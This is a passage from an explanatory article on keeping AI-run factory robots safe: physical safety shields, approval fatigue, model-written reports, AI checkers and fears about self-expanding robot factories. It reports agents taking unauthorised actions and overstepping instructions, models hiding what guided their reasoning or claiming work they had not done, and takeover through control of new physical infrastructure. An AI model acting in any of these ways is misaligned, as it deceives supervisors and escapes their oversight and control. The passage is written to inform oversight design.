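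Suppose the arm is moving at 1 metre per second towards a worker's hand and needs 0.2 seconds to stop. It travels 10 centimetres while braking, and the hand could travel 32. If the tracking system can be wrong by 5 centimetres, contact is possible within 47 centimetres. At 60 centimetres, the step passes. At 40, the shield has to check the energy. If the moving part of the arm has a mass of 4 kilograms, its energy is

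½ × 4 kg × (1 m/s)² = 2 joules

If the limit for a hand were 0.5 joules, the arm could keep moving at half the speed, because halving the speed cuts the energy to a quarter. The masses, distances and limits here are invented, but the shield does use this rule. The shield works much like a light curtain that moves with the person, except that it lets the robot slow down where a curtain would stop it.

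Distinguishing pushing from trapping saves a lot of production time. Thumm and colleagues cite experiments which found that a person who can move away may safely take up to 20 times as much force as one the robot has trapped. A shield that treated every contact as trapping would therefore slow the arm far more than necessary. Thumm and colleagues also criticise a simpler rule that treats any contact below 250 millimetres per second as safe, which appears in the final draft of the current robot standard. A heavy robot can exceed the force limits even at that speed, and the rule covers only blunt shapes.

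The guarantee depends on several assumptions. The shield has to receive the person's position, within a known error and delay, and the researchers used a motion-tracking system for this. They say that laser scanners or depth cameras could also work, but all three may miss a technician crouching behind a pallet. The shield also covers only the first half second of a contact. If the arm keeps pressing on a trapped hand, another system has to release it.

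Shields can also make the robot worse at its job. *X-Safe* (2026) notes that replacing unsafe movements with stops reduces performance, and its design instead corrects a movement while keeping its direction. But *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) warns that corrections can push the model away from the behaviour in its demonstrations. If a shield moves the arm 20 centimetres aside to avoid a worker, the wrist camera may show the bin from an angle that no demonstration included. The arm stays within its limits, but the model may fail to pick up the bag, and the supervisor then gets another call. The proposed remedy is to train the model on more varied demonstrations.

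AI agents took unauthorised actions on real computer systems in 2026. A shield should therefore run on its own hardware, and only a person at the machine with a key should be able to change its limits.

### Harm within every physical limit

A shield checks how the robot moves, but not what the movement is for. A robot could leave a brake bolt loose, put the wrong label on a bottle of solvent or slowly open a gas valve, all at a permitted speed and force, in its permitted area, with nobody nearby. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) states that its filter acts only on commanded motion. This helps when fitting the filter to different models, but it also means the filter cannot check whether the bolt is tight.

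The same filter depends on another AI model, a vision-language model that interprets pictures and text, to identify the hazard before the task starts. A detector then locates the hazardous object, and the filter keeps the arm away from it even if the object moves. If the model identifies the kettle but misses the soldering iron, the filter may protect people accurately from the kettle but not from the soldering iron.

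Engineers can add specific limits for harms they foresee, such as a torque sensor that rejects a loose bolt. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) investigates a more flexible approach, in which people write safety rules in ordinary language. A trained critic estimates whether each proposed action obeys the rule, and if not, a second controller trained to act safely takes over. This could work for "keep the blade away from the cable", but it is much less likely to work for "do not make anything dangerous", because a harmful task can consist entirely of harmless movements. Somebody therefore has to judge the task itself, with accurate information and enough time to decide.

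### Approvals that come faster than anyone can read

Some of the best measurements of AI agents asking people for approval come from software development, where this happens on a large scale. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent approved 93% of the agent's requests for permission. The users were not necessarily careless, since most of the requests may have been harmless. But approving requests can become automatic, like pressing "reset" on a machine that keeps stopping for dust.

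Many users stop answering requests altogether. In another analysis, published in February 2026, Anthropic found that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They had moved from approving each action (in the loop) to watching and stepping in when needed (on the loop). That is often sensible for software, because a programmer can usually restore an earlier version. It is riskier with a robot, because a part drilled in the wrong place can't be restored.

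Approving every cycle in a factory would be even less practical than approving every task at Naruse Dam. Ten robots working at Xiaomi's pace would send the supervisor a request every 7.6 seconds, which leaves no time to look at the part.

Firm limits can remove most of these requests. Anthropic reported in 2025 that confining its agent to certain files and network connections cut permission requests by 84% in its own use. A shield could do the same in a factory. The supervisor would not have to approve movements within the shield's limits, and could spend her time on requests to use a new material, enter another area or start an unfamiliar job.

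### Reports written by the model

The supervisor of an unstaffed factory may start her day by reading a summary such as "cleared a jam in cell 4, no damage". If the model that cleared the jam also wrote the summary, she is relying on it to report its own mistakes. Automation bias makes her less likely to question a fluent report.

Tests on text models give some idea of how unreliable such reports can be. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put hints in test questions. When the models used a hint to reach an answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. In August 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 2% of GPT-5's reasoning responses in ordinary use were deceptive, compared with nearly 5% for its earlier model o3. Deceptive responses included, for example, those in which the model claimed to have done something it had not.

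These models are more than a year old, and none of them was running a factory, so the percentages may not apply to current models that do. Even a low rate would be a problem, though. If 2% of 300 weekly reports were false, the supervisor would receive six false reports and could not tell them from the true ones by their wording.

She can protect herself with records the model cannot write or edit, such as the gate log, the power meter and the fixed cameras. Kumar Sokka, who proposes giving humanoid robots badges, told Automotive Manufacturing Solutions that most plants keep machine data, identity records and door logs in three unconnected places. He wants a single timeline that shows which robot went where, with which software and on whose authority. He also wants a way to cut off a robot's access within seconds if it behaves oddly. Both are useful even if the robot never falsifies a report,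 because its reports will still omit anything its camera missed.

### A second AI as the checker

A company with too many approvals and reports for people to review can have another AI model read them. Anthropic has done this for its coding agent. In Anthropic's own tests, the checker wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of a small set of real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. That miss rate reduces the number of such cases by a factor of about six, less than the factor of ten that refineries usually assume for an operator responding to an alarm. However, the checker can examine every action without the lapses that boredom causes in people.

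The factor of six applies only to errors like those in the test. Two AI models may make the same mistake, just as two alarms that share a sensor can fail together. In 2025, Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the answers of hundreds of language models. On one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. A checker from a different company may therefore add less protection than hoped.

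The model that checks a robot may also rely on the same cameras as the model that runs it. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* compares eleven vision-language models as detectors of robot failures, but even the best can judge only what the cameras show. At Siemens, a large share of the failures began with a poor camera view. If the first model cannot tell from an image that the robot is holding two transparent bags, a second model given the same image may miss it too.

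A scale under the box would detect the extra bag immediately, and a bar at the height of the lid would catch anything sticking up. These checks are cheap, and nothing a model says can change their results. They work only for faults that somebody has anticipated, so an AI checker is still worth adding to look for others.

### Factories that build more robots

An AI-run factory that makes robots produces more machines for AI to run. *The Industrial Explosion*, by Forethought, a research group that studies advanced AI, predicts that AI will first direct human workers and later run fully autonomous robot factories. It warns that many routes to an AI takeover involve gaining control of new physical infrastructure. RAND, an American research institute, thinks the benefits of advanced robots probably outweigh the risks in many settings, but warns that combining human-level AI with mobile, dexterous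 robots could create serious vulnerabilities. A personal essay, *Why Embodied AI Is the Red Line We Cannot Cross*, argues for keeping advanced AI out of robots altogether.

A less drastic proposal is to require a person's approval before such a factory expands, changes its product or installs a new model. The best argument for this is that machine-safety rules assess one machine at a time. A million copies of a robot can each pass every test of speed and force without anyone having to establish who could stop them all.

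VDMA, the German machine builders' association, believes machine safety is already strictly regulated, including the use of AI, according to PlasticPortal's *VDMA calls on the EU to reduce bureaucracy*. Its members would benefit from lighter rules, but it doesn't oppose regulation as such. In a position paper, it preferred keeping the original AI rules to accepting a complicated compromise. VDMA's argument is fairly strong when the danger is a robot crushing a worker, because shields, fences and stopping distances address that danger. It doesn't answer Forethought's concern, which would remain even if every robot worked perfectly.

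Others expect competition to remove the approvals regardless of the law. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the AI 2027 forecast, imagines governments converting car factories to build robots, as they converted factories in wartime, and sees "enormous pressure" to do so, according to a summary of his interview with Rodriguez. The pressure is already visible on a small scale. UBTech's chief brand officer told the Financial Times that BYD may fall behind if Tesla puts its own humanoids on the production line. The remark is a sales pitch, but BYD's managers can presumably see the same risk.

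How far a company falls behind while waiting for approval depends on how fast factories grow. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* estimates that a fully automated economy would double its physical output about once a year. A company that waited two weeks for permission to expand would then fall about 3% behind a rival that did not wait, which many companies could bear. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* discusses a case for doubling every week. At that speed, the rival would be four times as large as the company after two weeks, and no company or country would wait unless its rivals had to wait too.

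There are good reasons to doubt the faster figure. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a debate between Cotra and Lee, the sceptical side points out that Waymo's self-driving cars basically work, yet the company still needs years to build and deploy enough of them. AI Prospects' *Toward deep automation* predicts that AI will transform manufacturing, but not through large numbers of humanoid robots building more humano, robots. Lebanon24 cites a Barclays forecast of about 11 million humanoids at work in China by 2035, and a Morgan Stanley estimate that no more than 12,000 were sold last year. Sales would have to grow by more than 80% a year for a decade to reach the forecast.

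As long as the time it takes to pour concrete and deliver machine tools limits growth, having a person decide on each new factory adds very little delay. A government could make that decision part of approving the building permit or the grid connection, which the factory needs anyway and which a person can still refuse.
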